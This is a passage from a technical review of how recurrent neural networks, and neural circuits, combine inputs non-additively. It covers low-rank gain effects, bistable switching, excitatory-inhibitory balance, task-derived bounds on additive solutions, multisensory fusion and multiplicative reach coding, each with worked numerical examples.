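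Positive feedback amplifies the residual more than the response. For a unit whose steady state satisfies h = φ(wh + x), feedback multiplies the response to a weak input by A = 1/(1 − wφ′), a residual from φ″ by A³, and a residual from the cubic term by A⁴. For a tanh unit with w = 0.5, A is 2, and two steady inputs of 0.1 give D = −0.025, or 6.9 per cent of the combined response, compared with −0.002 and 1.0 per cent without feedback. Negative feedback makes the unit more nearly additive because A is less than 1. With w = −1, the tanh unit's weak response halves and its cubic residual shrinks to a sixteenth.

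### One collective variable and its gain

In a large network, each unit receives input from many others, so it isn't obvious how the curvature of single units affects the network as a whole. This effect can be calculated in low-rank networks. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) derives the equations for any rank, and the main effect already appears in the rank-one case.

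Let zᵢ be the total input to unit i, and measure time in units of the single-unit time constant. The weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units, and an external input of strength u reaches unit i with weight Iᵢ:

dzᵢ/dt = −zᵢ + mᵢ (1/N) Σ nⱼ φ(zⱼ) + Iᵢ u.

Recurrent input always arrives along the pattern m, so under a constant input the state settles into the form zᵢ = κmᵢ + uIᵢ. A single collective variable κ then describes the recurrent activity. Substituting this form gives

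dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ nⱼ φ(κmⱼ + uIⱼ).

Now suppose that the loadings mᵢ, nᵢ and Iᵢ of each unit come from a joint Gaussian distribution with zero mean, and that m and I are uncorrelated. In a large network, the sum becomes the expected value of nφ(z). For zero-mean Gaussian variables, this equals the covariance of n and z times the expected value of φ′(z). The covariance is σ_mn κ + σ_nI u, where σ_mn is the covariance of m and n and σ_nI that of n and I, so

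dκ/dt = −κ + g(σ_mn κ + σ_nI u).

The effective gain g is the average slope of the units' activation function at their current operating points. It depends on the variance of the units' total input, Δ = σ_m² κ² + σ_I² u². For a saturating function, a larger variance puts more units on the flat parts of the curve, so g falls. If g were constant, the equation would be linear and D would be zero.

Two inputs along orthogonal patterns contribute separately to the variance, which becomes Δ = σ_m² κ² + σ_a² a² + σ_b² b². Each input therefore lowers the gain for the other, even if no unit responds strongly to both.

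The activation function φ(z) = erf(√π z/2), which resembles tanh, gives the gain in closed form:

g = 1/√(1 + πΔ/2).

The table shows the steady states for σ_mn = 0.5, inputs of strength 1 and patterns with a variance of 1. The vector n has a covariance of 0.5 with both a and b but is uncorrelated with a third pattern, c.

| Input | Δ | Gain g | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a alone, or b alone | 1.18 | 0.592 | 0.421 |
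| a and b | 2.36 | 0.461 | 0.599 |
| c alone | 1.00 | 0.624 | 0 |
| a and c | 2.10 | 0.482 | 0.318 |
| a at double strength | 4.20 | 0.363 | 0.443 |

For a and b, D = 0.599 − 0.421 − 0.421 = −0.243, which is 41 per cent of the combined response in magnitude. Doubling a instead of adding b gives a larger residual, −0.399, because the variance grows with the square of the strength along one pattern. Pattern c produces no κ on its own, but it reduces the response to a by about a quarter, giving D = −0.103. If n selected a and b with opposite signs, κ and D would both be zero when the two patterns were present together, although the gain would still have fallen.

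In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) built a network in which c arises naturally. The network had to respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, so they set n equal to the input pattern of A and m equal to the readout weights. B alone drives the units strongly but produces no output. By the calculation above, B would still weaken the output if it accompanied A. Their networks also had random connections, which add to the variance of the units' input and lower the gain further.

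An input that does not overlap with n can also speed up the loss of a memory. If κ holds a small trace of an earlier pulse, the trace decays at the rate 1 − gσ_mn. With σ_mn = 0.9 and no other input, the time constant is 10. While c is present at strength 1, g falls to 0.62 and the time constant to 2.3. Over five time units, κ then drops to 11 per cent of its starting value, compared with 61 per cent without c. When c ends, the gain recovers but the lost activity does not return, so D remains negative until the memory has faded.

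In the rank-one equation, the part of zᵢ that comes directly from the inputs is additive, so the residual in unit i's total input is mᵢ times the residual in κ. In a network of rank R, the residuals from all pairs of inputs span at most R dimensions. An experimenter can check this by collecting the residuals from many pairs and counting the dimensions they span. The check requires the units' total inputs because φ spreads the residuals in the firing rates over more dimensions.

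*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) showed that four overlaps between the input, recurrent and readout vectors completely determine the output of a linear rank-one network. The lengths of the vectors affect how the network learns but not its output. In the nonlinear Gaussian network, however, the lengths of m and I enter Δ. Two networks with the same four overlaps would produce the same output if they were linear, but they can have very different residuals when their units saturate.

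These results are exact only for networks with infinitely many units and Gaussian loadings. Training can produce other distributions of loadings, and some of them allow computations that a single gain cannot support.

### Context inputs that gate one population

In the single-population equation, g multiplies the effect of every input. A context signal that lowers g weakens a and b by the same factor, so it cannot make the network respond to a while ignoring b. Several populations with different gains can do so. If a share αₚ of the units belongs to population p, the equation becomes

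dκ/dt = −κ + Σ αₚ gₚ (σ_mn,p κ + σ_na,p a + σ_nb,p b),

where each population has its own covariances and its own gain.

For example, suppose the network has two equal halves, with σ_mn set to zero in both. The first half passes on a and the second passes on b, each with a covariance of 2. Without context, weak stimuli give κ ≈ a + b. A context input that adds a variance of 15 to the second half lowers that half's gain to 0.20, so κ ≈ a + 0.2b. Since the context alone produces no κ, D is −0.8b for context with b and zero for context with a. Measuring D between context and each stimulus therefore shows which stimulus the context gates.

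The residual can also be positive. If a bias of −1.5 holds a population on the flat part of the erf function, its gain for weak stimuli is 0.17. A context input that adds 1.5 to every unit cancels this bias and moves the units to the steepest part, where the gain is 1. A weak stimulus then has almost six times the effect it has alone.

Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, found this kind of gating in a trained network. Its task resembled one in which rats heard a sound and had to respond to either its pitch or its location, depending on the context. A rank-one network learned the task perfectly. To find out how many populations it needed, they grouped the units by their loadings and drew new loadings at random, keeping only the statistics of each group. The resampled networks needed at least three groups to perform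 about as well as the trained ones. One population passed on stimulus A, another passed on stimulus B, and the gain of the third did not depend on context. The context input for A pushed the B population to high firing rates, where its gain was low, and the context input for B did the same to the A population.

The network therefore predicted that each gating population would fire less before the stimulus in the context where it passes its stimulus on. Barbosa and colleagues used this difference to look for the populations in recordings from the rats' auditory cortex, and found a similar structure. However, firing rate is only an indirect sign of gain, and the recordings do not show the connections.

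*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) calculates what networks of each rank can do. It defines the effective coupling from an input to κ as the average of φ′(zᵢ)Iᵢnᵢ over units, which equals gσ_nI in the single-population case. Context can change φ′, and therefore how the input enters the network. In a rank-one network, n alone determines which patterns of activity the network retains, and context cannot change n, so context must act on the input's effect as it arrives.

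Their rank-three network has an intermediate variable for each stimulus. The stimulus first drives its intermediate variable, which then drives the decision variable. With both a direct and an indirect route, the total coupling is

E(total) = E(input → decision) + E(input → intermediate) × E(intermediate → decision).

Zhang and colleagues built a network that used only the indirect route and in which context changed only the last factor. The intermediate variables carried both stimuli equally well in either context, but only the relevant stimulus reached the decision. When they averaged activity over trials and projected it onto axes for choice and stimulus, the rank-one and rank-three networks looked alike.

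The early time course of D differs between the two designs. After a brief pulse, the context's effect on the decision variable at first grows in proportion to time in the rank-one network, because the gate is on the direct route. In the rank-three network, the effect at first grows with the square of time, because the pulse must first build up the intermediate variable. If the decision variable sums pulses without decaying, D then grows with every gated pulse in both networks.

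### Weak inputs that switch the state together

With saturating units, strong feedback can produce two stable states. In the single-population equation without input, a non-zero fixed point requires gσ_mn = 1. The gain g cannot exceed 1, so such points exist only if σ_mn is greater than 1. For the erf function with σ_m² = 1, they lie at κ = ±√(2(σ_mn² − 1)/π), or ±1.38 for σ_mn = 2.

Suppose the network starts at κ = −1.38 and receives inputs that n selects strongly, but whose patterns are too small to add much variance. Let s = σ_nI u be their total drive. As s increases, the lower state rises gradually until it disappears at s = 0.471 and κ jumps to the upper state. Two sustained inputs, each with a drive of 0.3, raise κ to −1.13 separately and to 1.70 together, so D = 1.70 + 1.13 + 1.13 − 1.38 = 2.58. After the inputs end, κ settles at 1.38 if the network received both and at −1.38 otherwise.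 The residual is then 2.76, and without noise it is permanent.

The size and sign of D depend on which inputs can switch the state on their own. The table gives D after the inputs end, assuming they lasted long enough to complete any switch.

| Drive from a | Drive from b | Runs that switch | Final D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Only both together | +2.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | a alone, and both together | 0 |
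| 0.5 | 0.5 | Each alone, and both together | −2.76 |

A strongly bistable network can pass the additivity test at some amplitudes. Varying the two input amplitudes independently reveals abrupt steps in the network's response, whereas smooth saturation would produce gradual changes.

Just above the threshold, κ stays near where the lower state disappeared for a time proportional to 1/√(s − 0.471). This delay is roughly 24 time constants for a drive of 0.50 and 43 for 0.48. D therefore stays small for a long time and then rises abruptly. If the inputs end too early, κ falls back and D disappears.

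Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this jump to detect whether the average of a noisy input exceeded a threshold. Bringing the overlap between m and n closer to the value at which bistability begins made the network average its input over a longer time but also lowered the threshold. The two states were hard to see in individual units, whose activity stayed far from saturation. Because of the noise, the same average input switched the state in only some trials, and the probability of a response varied smoothly with the average input. Averaging over trials can therefore hide the jump. If a and b each switch the network in 10 per cent of trials and both together do so in 70 per cent, the average D in the example above is 1.38, although no single trial ends near the average state. The jump is visible in the distribution of final states over single trials.

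A context input can also move the threshold. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built a rank-two network in which each of two stimuli could trigger a switch in only one of two contexts, because the context cue shifted the threshold for the irrelevant stimulus. This produces the same kind of selection as population gating, but a stimulus close to the threshold has an all-or-none effect instead of a reduced one.

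*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) describes trained networks of this kind as a graph. The nodes are stable states, and each link is a path that the network can take if pushed hard enough. The link's excitability threshold measures how large the push must be. In a network trained to store two bits, activity usually occupied few dimensions but used additional ones while switching. Ceni and colleagues warn that reducing the data to the directions with the most variance can therefore miss how the network switches.

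### Competition between attractors

When two inputs drive the network towards different states, activity in one direction can suppress the other. Beiran and colleagues showed that a network with a single zero-mean Gaussian population has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank, if the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are real and distinct. This limit arises because all directions share one gain. Suppose two orthogonal patterns have eigenvalues of 2 and 1.6, and each would sustain itself alone. Once the first pattern reaches its fixed point, the gain is 1/2. The second pattern's growth rate is then −1 + 1.6/2 = −0.2, so it decays with a time constant of 5.

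In a noise-free run that starts from zero, a brief pulse along the first pattern leaves that pattern's variable at 1.38, and a brief pulse along the second leaves the second variable at 1.00. After both pulses, the first variable ends at 1.38 and the second at 0. D is therefore zero for the stronger pattern and approaches −1.00 for the weaker one. The competition between the patterns takes longer when their eigenvalues are closer together.

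If the eigenvalues are equal, the stable states form a ring, and two equal pulses bring the network to a point on it halfway between the two patterns. Each variable reaches only 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the value it would reach alone, which gives D = −0.29 times that value in both directions. In a finite network, chance correlations between the loadings break the symmetry. Beiran and colleagues found that activity moved quickly to the predicted ring and then drifted slowly along it to one of a few fixed points. D would thus show a blend of the two patterns if measured early and one dominant pattern if measured late.

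These examples have an unstable resting state, so noise will eventually move even R(0) to one of the attractors. Beiran and colleagues describe a two-population network that avoids this problem. One population provides negative feedback on κ but saturates early, while the other provides positive feedback and saturates late. Suppose the two populations are equal in size, with covariances of m and n of −6 and 7, and variances of m of 1.9 and 0.1. The average feedback is then 0.5 at rest, which is too weak to sustain activity. It reaches 1 when κ is about 0.41, and beyond that κ grows until it settles at 6.5. A pulse that moves κ by 0.3 dies away on its own, but two such pulses delivered together switch the network. D then rises to 6.5, even though every unit has a saturating activation function.

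### Integrators whose nonlinearities cancel

The sign of the curvature in single units therefore doesn't determine the sign of D in the network, and the curvature can also cancel almost completely. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,000 nonlinear units to integrate several input channels at once. For each channel, the target was a running sum that lost a fixed fraction at every step:

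y(t+1) = γ[y(t) + s x(t+1)],

where γ is slightly below 1 and s sets the scale. Every target is a weighted sum of past inputs from its own channel, so a perfect network would have additive outputs.

For one channel with ReLU units, they found that the total input to every unit was proportional to the integral y, with a positive slope for some units and a negative slope for others. If L is the vector of slopes, the hidden state is

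h = max(y, 0) L₊ + max(−y, 0) L₋,

where L₊ contains the positive slopes and L₋ the sizes of the negative ones. One population of units is active when the integral is positive, and the other when it is negative. Training then arranged the recurrent weights so that W L₊ = γL and W L₋ = −γL. The recurrent input at the next step is therefore

W h = γ[max(y, 0) − max(−y, 0)] L = γyL,

because, as with the earlier pair of opposed ReLU units, the expression in brackets equals y. The new external input adds γsxL, which makes the total input γ(y + sx)L. This is the updated integral times L, so the argument repeats at every step. The readout gives L₊ a weight of 1 and L₋ a weight of −1, so the same cancellation takes place at the output.

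Suppose one input sequence brings the integral to 3 and another brings it to −2, so that both together bring it to 1. The activity along L₊ is 3, 0 and 1 in the three runs, which gives D = −2. Along L₋ it is 0, 2 and 0, which also gives D = −2. The hidden state is therefore far from additive, with a residual of −2(L₊ + L₋), but the recurrent weights and the readout both map this vector to zero. Each step creates a new residual in the hidden units, and none of it reaches the next step's total input or the output.

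When the loadings have zero mean, half the units of a ReLU network without biases have a positive total input, whatever the variance. The effective gain in the Gaussian equation is therefore always 1/2, so κ obeys a linear equation in the limit of many units. This is not true of saturating units, because their average slope depends on the variance.

With several channels, the total inputs remained approximately linear in all the integrals. Each ReLU unit responded to its own weighted mixture of integrals and was active on one side of a boundary. For example, a unit that computes max(y₁ − y₂, 0) gives a non-zero D for the two channels even when both integrals are positive. Units with opposite preferences can cancel this residual as before. When Fanthomme and Monasson gave each channel its own set of input and readout units, training produced separate populations that no longer mixed the channels.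 Accuracy was about the same, so the task did not require mixing.

Sigmoid units cannot cancel exactly over a continuous range. In the trained networks, different units saturated at different values of the integral, so new units became active as the integral grew. Their combined response approximated a straight line. The error fell roughly as 1/√N and did not grow with sequence length, as long as the integral stayed within the range covered in training. The networks failed to generalise outside that range, so a test at higher amplitudes should reveal a residual.

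The cancellation was less complete in some networks than in others. If the total inputs are linear in the integrals, they occupy only as many directions as there are channels. Fanthomme and Monasson measured the activity outside the best subspace with that many dimensions, relative to the activity inside it. This ratio was 1.3 per cent for ReLU networks trained directly on the task, with one channel and with two. For sigmoid networks, it was 5.6 per cent with one channel and 33 per cent with two. Activity can also vary nonlinearly inside the subspace, so these figures are not values of D. For the ReLU networks, though, plots of the position within the subspace against the two integrals showed a linear relation. Fanthomme and Monasson also point out that there may be other ways to represent the integrals.

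### Balanced excitation and inhibition

Strong inhibition offers another route to additive responses. In the cortex, neurons receive thousands of excitatory and inhibitory inputs that nearly cancel. Baker, Zhu and Rosenbaum (2020), in *Nonlinear stimulus representations in neural circuits with approximate excitatory-inhibitory balance*, explain why theories of this balance predict linear responses. Let r be the average firing rates of the populations, W the connections between them and X the external input. The net input to the populations is a large coupling strength times Wr + X. If it is to stay moderate, Wr + X must be close to zero, which gives

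r = −W⁻¹X.

The rates are therefore linear in the input, whatever the neurons' activation function. As in the unit with negative feedback, the recurrent input compensates for the nonlinearity. The formula closely matched a simulation of 30,000 spiking neurons in two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one.

The formula fails when it predicts a negative rate, because neurons cannot fire less than zero times per second. Baker and colleagues proved that this will happen for some excitatory inputs in any network whose neurons are each either excitatory or inhibitory. The affected population then falls silent under excess inhibition, while the remaining ones balance among themselves. In this semi-balanced state, the rates satisfy

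r = max(Wr + X + r, 0),

which is also the equation for the fixed points of a ReLU network with recurrent weights W plus the identity.

A small example shows how D arises. Let two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population have the connections

| To | From excitatory 1 | From excitatory 2 | From inhibitory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Excitatory 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
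| Inhibitory | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Input a sends 1 to the first excitatory population and 0.5 to the inhibitory one. Input b sends 1 to the second excitatory population and 0.5 to the inhibitory one. With both inputs, the balanced formula gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5 for the excitatory populations and 1 for the inhibitory one, which are possible because none is negative. For a alone it gives 0.75, −0.25 and 0.5, so the second population falls silent and the actual rates are 0.8, 0 and 0.7. By symmetry, b alone gives 0, 0.8 and 0.7. The residuals, the combined response minus the sum of the separate responses, are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4.

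If every population also receives a constant background input of 2, the rates without a or b are 1, 1 and 2, no population falls silent in any of the four runs, and D is exactly zero. Background input can therefore restore additivity in a balanced network, whereas in a network of saturating units it can push more of them onto the flat part of the curve. D is negative for a population silenced only in one single-input run, and positive for a population silenced only in the combined run.

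When Baker and colleagues made one of the two external inputs in their simulation much stronger than the other, one excitatory population stopped firing and the relation between input and firing rates became nonlinear, as the theory predicted. They also built a semi-balanced spiking network that approximated a continuous version of exclusive-or, which no linear network can compute. The semi-balanced equation can have several solutions with different populations active. When it does, the response to combined inputs depends on the network's starting state as well as on the inputs.

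Balance between population averages does not imply balance in each neuron. Baker and colleagues also studied networks in which inhibitory connections adapted while the stimulus kept changing. These networks reached a semi-balanced state at the level of individual neurons, and different stimuli silenced different neurons.

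## Which tasks require a non-additive response

A network can respond non-additively because its task requires it, or only because its units saturate over the range of inputs it receives. We can calculate from a task's targets whether it requires a non-additive response, without training a network.

### A bound from the targets

Let y*(0), y*(a), y*(b) and y*(a+b) be the correct outputs for no input, for each pattern alone and for both together, and define

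V = |y*(a+b) + y*(0) − y*(a) − y*(b)|.

V is the size of the residual D that a perfect network would have. For an additive network, D is zero, so combining its four errors in the same way must give a result of size V. The sizes of the four errors therefore add up to at least V, and at least one of them is V/4 or more. The mean squared error over the four inputs is at least V²/16.

By the same argument, if a trained network is within ε of the target on all four inputs, its output residual must be at least V − 4ε.

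The table applies the bound to some logical functions of two inputs. The last column gives the outputs of the additive system with the smallest worst-case error, in the same order as the targets.

| Task | Targets for none, a, b, both | V | Best additive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 |
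| Copy a | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

For exclusive-or, an additive network errs by at least 0.5 on one of the inputs, and it does best by giving the same answer every time. Thresholding the output cannot help, because the threshold would have to lie below the outputs for a alone and b alone but above the outputs for neither and both. The first pair would then have a larger sum than the second, but in an additive network the two sums are equal. For AND, the smallest possible error is 0.25, and thresholding the additive outputs at 0.5 gives the correct answers. Of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, six have a V of 0, eight have a V of 1, and only exclusive-or and its opposite have a V of 2.

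In a recurrent network, a and b can arrive at different times. Suppose a network receives one of two symbols, receives one of the same two symbols again after a delay, and must output whether they matched. This task is exclusive-or with a delay, so no additive memory can solve it, however long the memory lasts.

The bound is the simplest case of a theorem about approximating a function of two variables by a sum g(x) + h(y), with g and h continuous. *A note on the approximation by a sum of two algebras* (Asgarova and Ismailov, 2024) uses closed paths of points whose steps alternate between changing only x and changing only y. Alternately adding and subtracting the target values along such a path, then dividing by the number of points, gives a lower limit on the error. The four corners of a rectangle form such a path and give V/4. If a best approximation exists, the largest limit over all closed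 paths equals the smallest achievable error. Diliberto and Straus proved this in 1951 for functions on a rectangle.

The limit also applies to networks that process each input nonlinearly but only add the results, because g and h can be nonlinear. Longer paths are useful when a task never presents all four corners of a rectangle.

The range of the inputs also affects how closely a sum can match the target. Suppose the target is the product xy. If x and y range from 0 to 1, V for the corners is 1, and the sum (x + y)/2 − 1/4 is never wrong by more than 0.25. If they range from −1 to 1, V is 4, and every sum has a worst error of at least 1, which is no better than always answering 0. The first case includes AND, which multiplies 0s and 1s, and the second includes exclusive-or, which multiplies −1s and 1s and reverses the sign.

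A task may still be non-additive if V is zero for one pair, since V may be nonzero for another. V/4 bounds the worst error, not the average error, so a large V on a rare combination may hardly affect average performance.

### Exclusive-or and AND in one recurrent network

Binary addition involves both logical cases. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained a two-unit tanh network to add two binary numbers. At each step, the network receives one digit of each number, starting with the least significant, and must output the corresponding digit of the sum. With no carry from the previous step, the output digit is the exclusive-or of the two inputs (V = 2) and the new carry is their AND (V = 1).

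In binary addition, a threshold turns the network's linear readout into a digit. That threshold would be enough to compute the carry if the carry were the final answer, but the network also needs the carry at the next step. Let a be the digits 1 and 1 at the first step, and let b be a single 1 at the second. The correct second output digit is 1 after a alone, 1 after b alone, and 0 after both, so V is 2. An earlier input must therefore change the effect of a later one. Anselmi found working solutions after training on as few as 16 additions, and proved that networks of two, three and four units can add numbers of any length without error.

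### Signals that exist only in coincidences

The same distinction applies in the multisensory tasks of Ghosh and colleagues, where noisy evidence builds up over time. At every step, two channels, such as sight and sound, each signal left, right or neither. The network must report the overall direction at the end.

In the classical version, the channels provide independent evidence. By default, each signal is correct with probability 0.4, wrong with probability 0.3 and neutral otherwise. The best strategy is to count the left and right signals in both channels and choose the more frequent direction, which requires only addition.

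In the comodulation version, every channel contains equal numbers of left, right and neutral signals, so neither channel alone reveals the answer. On a fraction of the steps, both channels signal the correct direction, and the remaining signals are in random order. The network has to detect which direction the channels agree on more often.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three kinds of spiking network. The first had 30 units for each channel, followed by 30 multisensory units that received input from both. The second had no multisensory units, so the channels met only at the linear output. The third also had no multisensory units, but it had an extra layer for each channel to control for depth. All had about 13,700 trainable parameters. The table shows their average test accuracy in per cent.

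| Task | With multisensory units | Without | Without, but deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, channels agree | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Classical, with single-channel and conflicting trials | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Comodulation | 96.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

On the classical tasks, multisensory units did not improve accuracy or the speed at which the networks gathered evidence. On the comodulation task, networks without these units stayed at chance, even when the left and right signals balanced only on average instead of exactly in every trial. The failing networks contained many nonlinear units, but each received only one channel, so their nonlinearities could not make the two inputs interact.

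The closed-path theorem shows why a sum fails. The table lists six trials of the shortest possible comodulation task. Each trial has three steps, and each channel has one left (L), one neutral (N) and one right (R) signal.

| Trial | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L N R | L R N | Left |
| 2 | N R L | L R N | Right |
| 3 | N R L | R N L | Left |
| 4 | R L N | R N L | Right |
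| 5 | R L N | N L R | Left |
| 6 | L N R | N L R | Right |

Each trial differs from the next in only one channel, as does the last from the first, so the six trials form a closed path. With targets of +1 for left and −1 for right, the alternating sum of the targets is 6, and any sum of two separate channel responses errs by at least 1 on some trial. No rectangle of four such trials has this alternating pattern, so V alone would not have revealed this error.

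Every channel sequence appears once in a left trial and once in a right trial. A sum of separate responses therefore has the same total over the left trials as over the right ones, so no threshold on it can classify all six trials correctly. The sum could still classify five correctly if each whole sequence had its own value. A score that weights all steps equally is identical in every trial, so it cannot distinguish left from right. Above-chance performance on a few memorised sequences therefore would not prove that a network uses a non-additive strategy, and a proper test should use long random sequences.

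### How much an interaction improves detection

Most tasks fall between these extremes. Ghosh and colleagues designed a detection task in which prey may be absent, and when present emits signals only at some moments. At other moments the channels carry background noise. The network must report whether the prey is on the left, on the right or absent.

The best strategy follows from a short calculation. Consider a simpler version in which prey is always present, and Nc channels each indicate one of Nd directions at every step. With probability p the prey is emitting, and each channel then indicates the correct direction with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability q = (1 − r)/(Nd − 1). Otherwise every direction is equally likely. If x channels indicate direction m at some step, the probability of those observations, supposing m is correct, is

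(1 − p) Nd^(−Nc) + p rˣ q^(Nc−x).

Dividing by the first term and taking the logarithm gives the evidence for m:

log(1 + b e^(cx)) + constant,

with c = log(r/q) and b = (q Nd)^Nc p/(1 − p). This is a softplus function, which is nearly flat for small x and rises in a nearly straight line for large x. The best strategy is to add up the channels that agree at each step, apply the softplus, add the results over time, and choose the direction with the highest total. The only departure from additivity is the softplus between the two additions.

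Suppose there are two channels and three directions, and r is 0.9. If the prey emits a signal on 10 per cent of steps, one channel indicating m raises the evidence for m by 0.042, and both together raise it by 0.591, or 14 times as much, because a lone signal is probably noise while two matching signals probably come from the prey. The ratio falls to 3.0 when the prey emits on 90 per cent of steps and to 2.1 at 99 per cent. When the prey emits on every step, the ratio is exactly 2 and the best strategy is additive. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments, which used dense signals, found linear fusion to be optimal.

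Responding non-additively often improves accuracy only slightly. Of 10,000 random settings of the two-channel detection task, 2,836 were neither too easy nor too hard. In those settings, the ideal non-additive observer's median advantage over the ideal additive observer was 0.73 percentage points, and the maximum was 13.7. The advantage was greatest for prey whose signals were rare but reliable. With more channels and directions, it reached 30 points.

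In the example with 10 per cent emission, V for the ideal evidence is 0.51, so an additive score must be wrong by at least 0.13 on some combination. An error of this size changes the answer only when the totals for two directions are close. Under many settings, remaining additive therefore lowers a network's accuracy by less than one point, so high accuracy on such a task is weak evidence of how the network combines its inputs.

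Results from trained networks matched these calculations. Spiking networks with and without multisensory units performed equally well when signals were dense and unreliable, but those with multisensory units did better when signals were sparse and reliable. In minimal networks with only two multisensory units, linear units were enough for the classical and dense tasks. The sparse and comodulation tasks required nonlinear units, but ReLU, sigmoid and softplus units worked equally well.

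### Super-additive units and what they contribute

If a task requires an interaction, we might expect to find it in the units that depart most from additivity. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues ranked the multisensory units in each network by additivity ratio and removed the highest or lowest ones. On sparse detection, performance fell most when they removed the most super-additive units, but on dense detection it fell most when they removed the least super-additive ones. Results on the comodulation task resembled those on sparse detection, and results on the classical task resembled those on dense detection.

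However, most units were super-additive on every task, including the classical task, which networks solve equally well without any multisensory units. The presence of super-additive units in a trained network is therefore no evidence that its task requires them.

The ratio also depends on other properties of a unit. Units that can accumulate evidence, because they have strong input weights or slowly decaying activity, were important on both detection tasks. Units whose activity decayed quickly were also important on sparse detection, probably because they respond best to signals that arrive together. Ghosh and colleagues regard the ratio as a convenient proxy for these properties, which are harder to measure in real neurons.

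An observer's choices alone can also show how it combines its inputs. For each trial, an experimenter can calculate the evidence for left and right under the additive and non-additive strategies, then select the trials on which the two strategies favor different directions. For example, a sequence may contain more left signals overall but more moments when both channels indicate right. On some of these sparse-detection trials, networks with multisensory units consistently chose one direction and the deeper networks without them chose the other. This test doesn't require access to hidden units, so it works equally well for an animal or a trained recurrent network.

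### What carries over to recurrent networks

The spiking networks had memory, because each unit's voltage decayed gradually, but all their connections ran forward from input to output. The limits on additive systems follow from the tasks, so they also apply to recurrent networks. However, recurrent networks don't need a separate multisensory layer, because recurrent connections can combine the two channels in any unit. A closer recurrent counterpart of the failing networks would be two recurrent networks, one per channel, whose outputs are added.

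*Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time* (Anil, Goodman and Ghosh, 2025) extended the detection task to fully recurrent ReLU networks. The prey emitted its signals in bursts of one to eight steps, while the average number of signal steps per trial stayed the same. With one-step bursts, successive steps were independent, and the recurrent networks performed as well as the non-additive strategy, which outperformed the additive one.

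Longer bursts introduce a second kind of interaction, between time steps. If the prey has just emitted a signal, it is probably still emitting, so new evidence should count for more. In the simplest case, where bursts last two steps and always begin on odd-numbered ones, the two steps act like extra channels. The softplus should then apply to the number of matching signals across both steps, so adding the evidence from each step separately is no longer optimal. In the experiments, recurrent networks could exploit longer bursts, unlike strategies that treated steps as independent.

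The interactions did not have to extend far in time. A model that looked up every possible combination of signals within a three-step window had 729 parameters, while the recurrent network had 10,903. The window model did better than the recurrent network on short bursts and surprisingly well on long ones. Recurrent networks with about as many parameters as the window model did much worse. A linear model gains nothing from a window, because the order in which it adds its inputs makes no difference.

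### Multiplicative coding of two reaches

A recurrent network can also multiply its inputs internally when its output does not require it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence*, recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys that had to remember two targets and then touch them in order. They modelled each neuron's firing rate as

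a₁ cos(θ₁ − θp) + a₂ cos(θ₂ − θp) + b cos(θ₁ − θp) cos(θ₂ − θp) + constant,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the two movements and θp is the neuron's preferred direction. The coefficient b measures an interaction between the movements. While the monkeys waited, b was above chance but a₂ was not. After the first movement began, a₂ rose and an additive model fitted better than a multiplicative one. The advantage of the multiplicative model during preparation was small to medium.

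Wang and colleagues then trained 100 recurrent networks of 200 units each on the same task. The networks received both directions and a go signal, and had to output the current direction and strength of movement. They did this accurately, with an average R² of 0.94. The three coefficients followed a similar time course to those in the monkeys. The multiplicative term was strong during preparation, and the additive term peaked around the second movement.

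The target outputs do not explain the interaction between the two direction inputs. The correct output depends only on the first direction during the first reach and only on the second direction during the second reach. If the timing is the same in every trial, the output at each moment is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so V is zero. The go signal, however, must interact with the directions if its timing varies between trials. Before the signal, the correct output is zero for every direction. After it, the output along one axis is +1 for a rightward reach and −1 for a leftward reach, so V is 2.

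One possible benefit of the multiplication is that it stores the second direction without disturbing the first. A population vector adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by its firing rate. An additive a₂ term pulls this vector towards the second movement. The multiplicative term equals

½ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + ½ cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2θp),

whose contribution cancels when the preferred directions are evenly spread. In a simulation of 200 neurons by Wang and colleagues, the multiplicative code left the population vector pointing in the first direction, while the additive code shifted it. But their additive model gives each neuron the same preferred direction for both movements. With different preferred directions, an additive network could also store the second movement in activity that the readout ignores.

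Removing units with large coefficients from the trained networks did not reduce performance significantly more or less than removing units with small ones, so it is still unclear whether the multiplicative activity helps the networks.

The regression also assumes cosine tuning, which calculating D directly does not require. For example, D can be calculated from the four double reaches that combine a first movement at 0° or 60° with a second movement at 180° or 240°, all of which were in the networks' training set. The full set of 30 double reaches provides 13 independent comparisons of this kind for each unit. Two of the monkeys performed only a simpler version with 12 double reaches, which provides only one such comparison, so distinguishing addition from multiplication in their data depends heavily on the cosine assumption.

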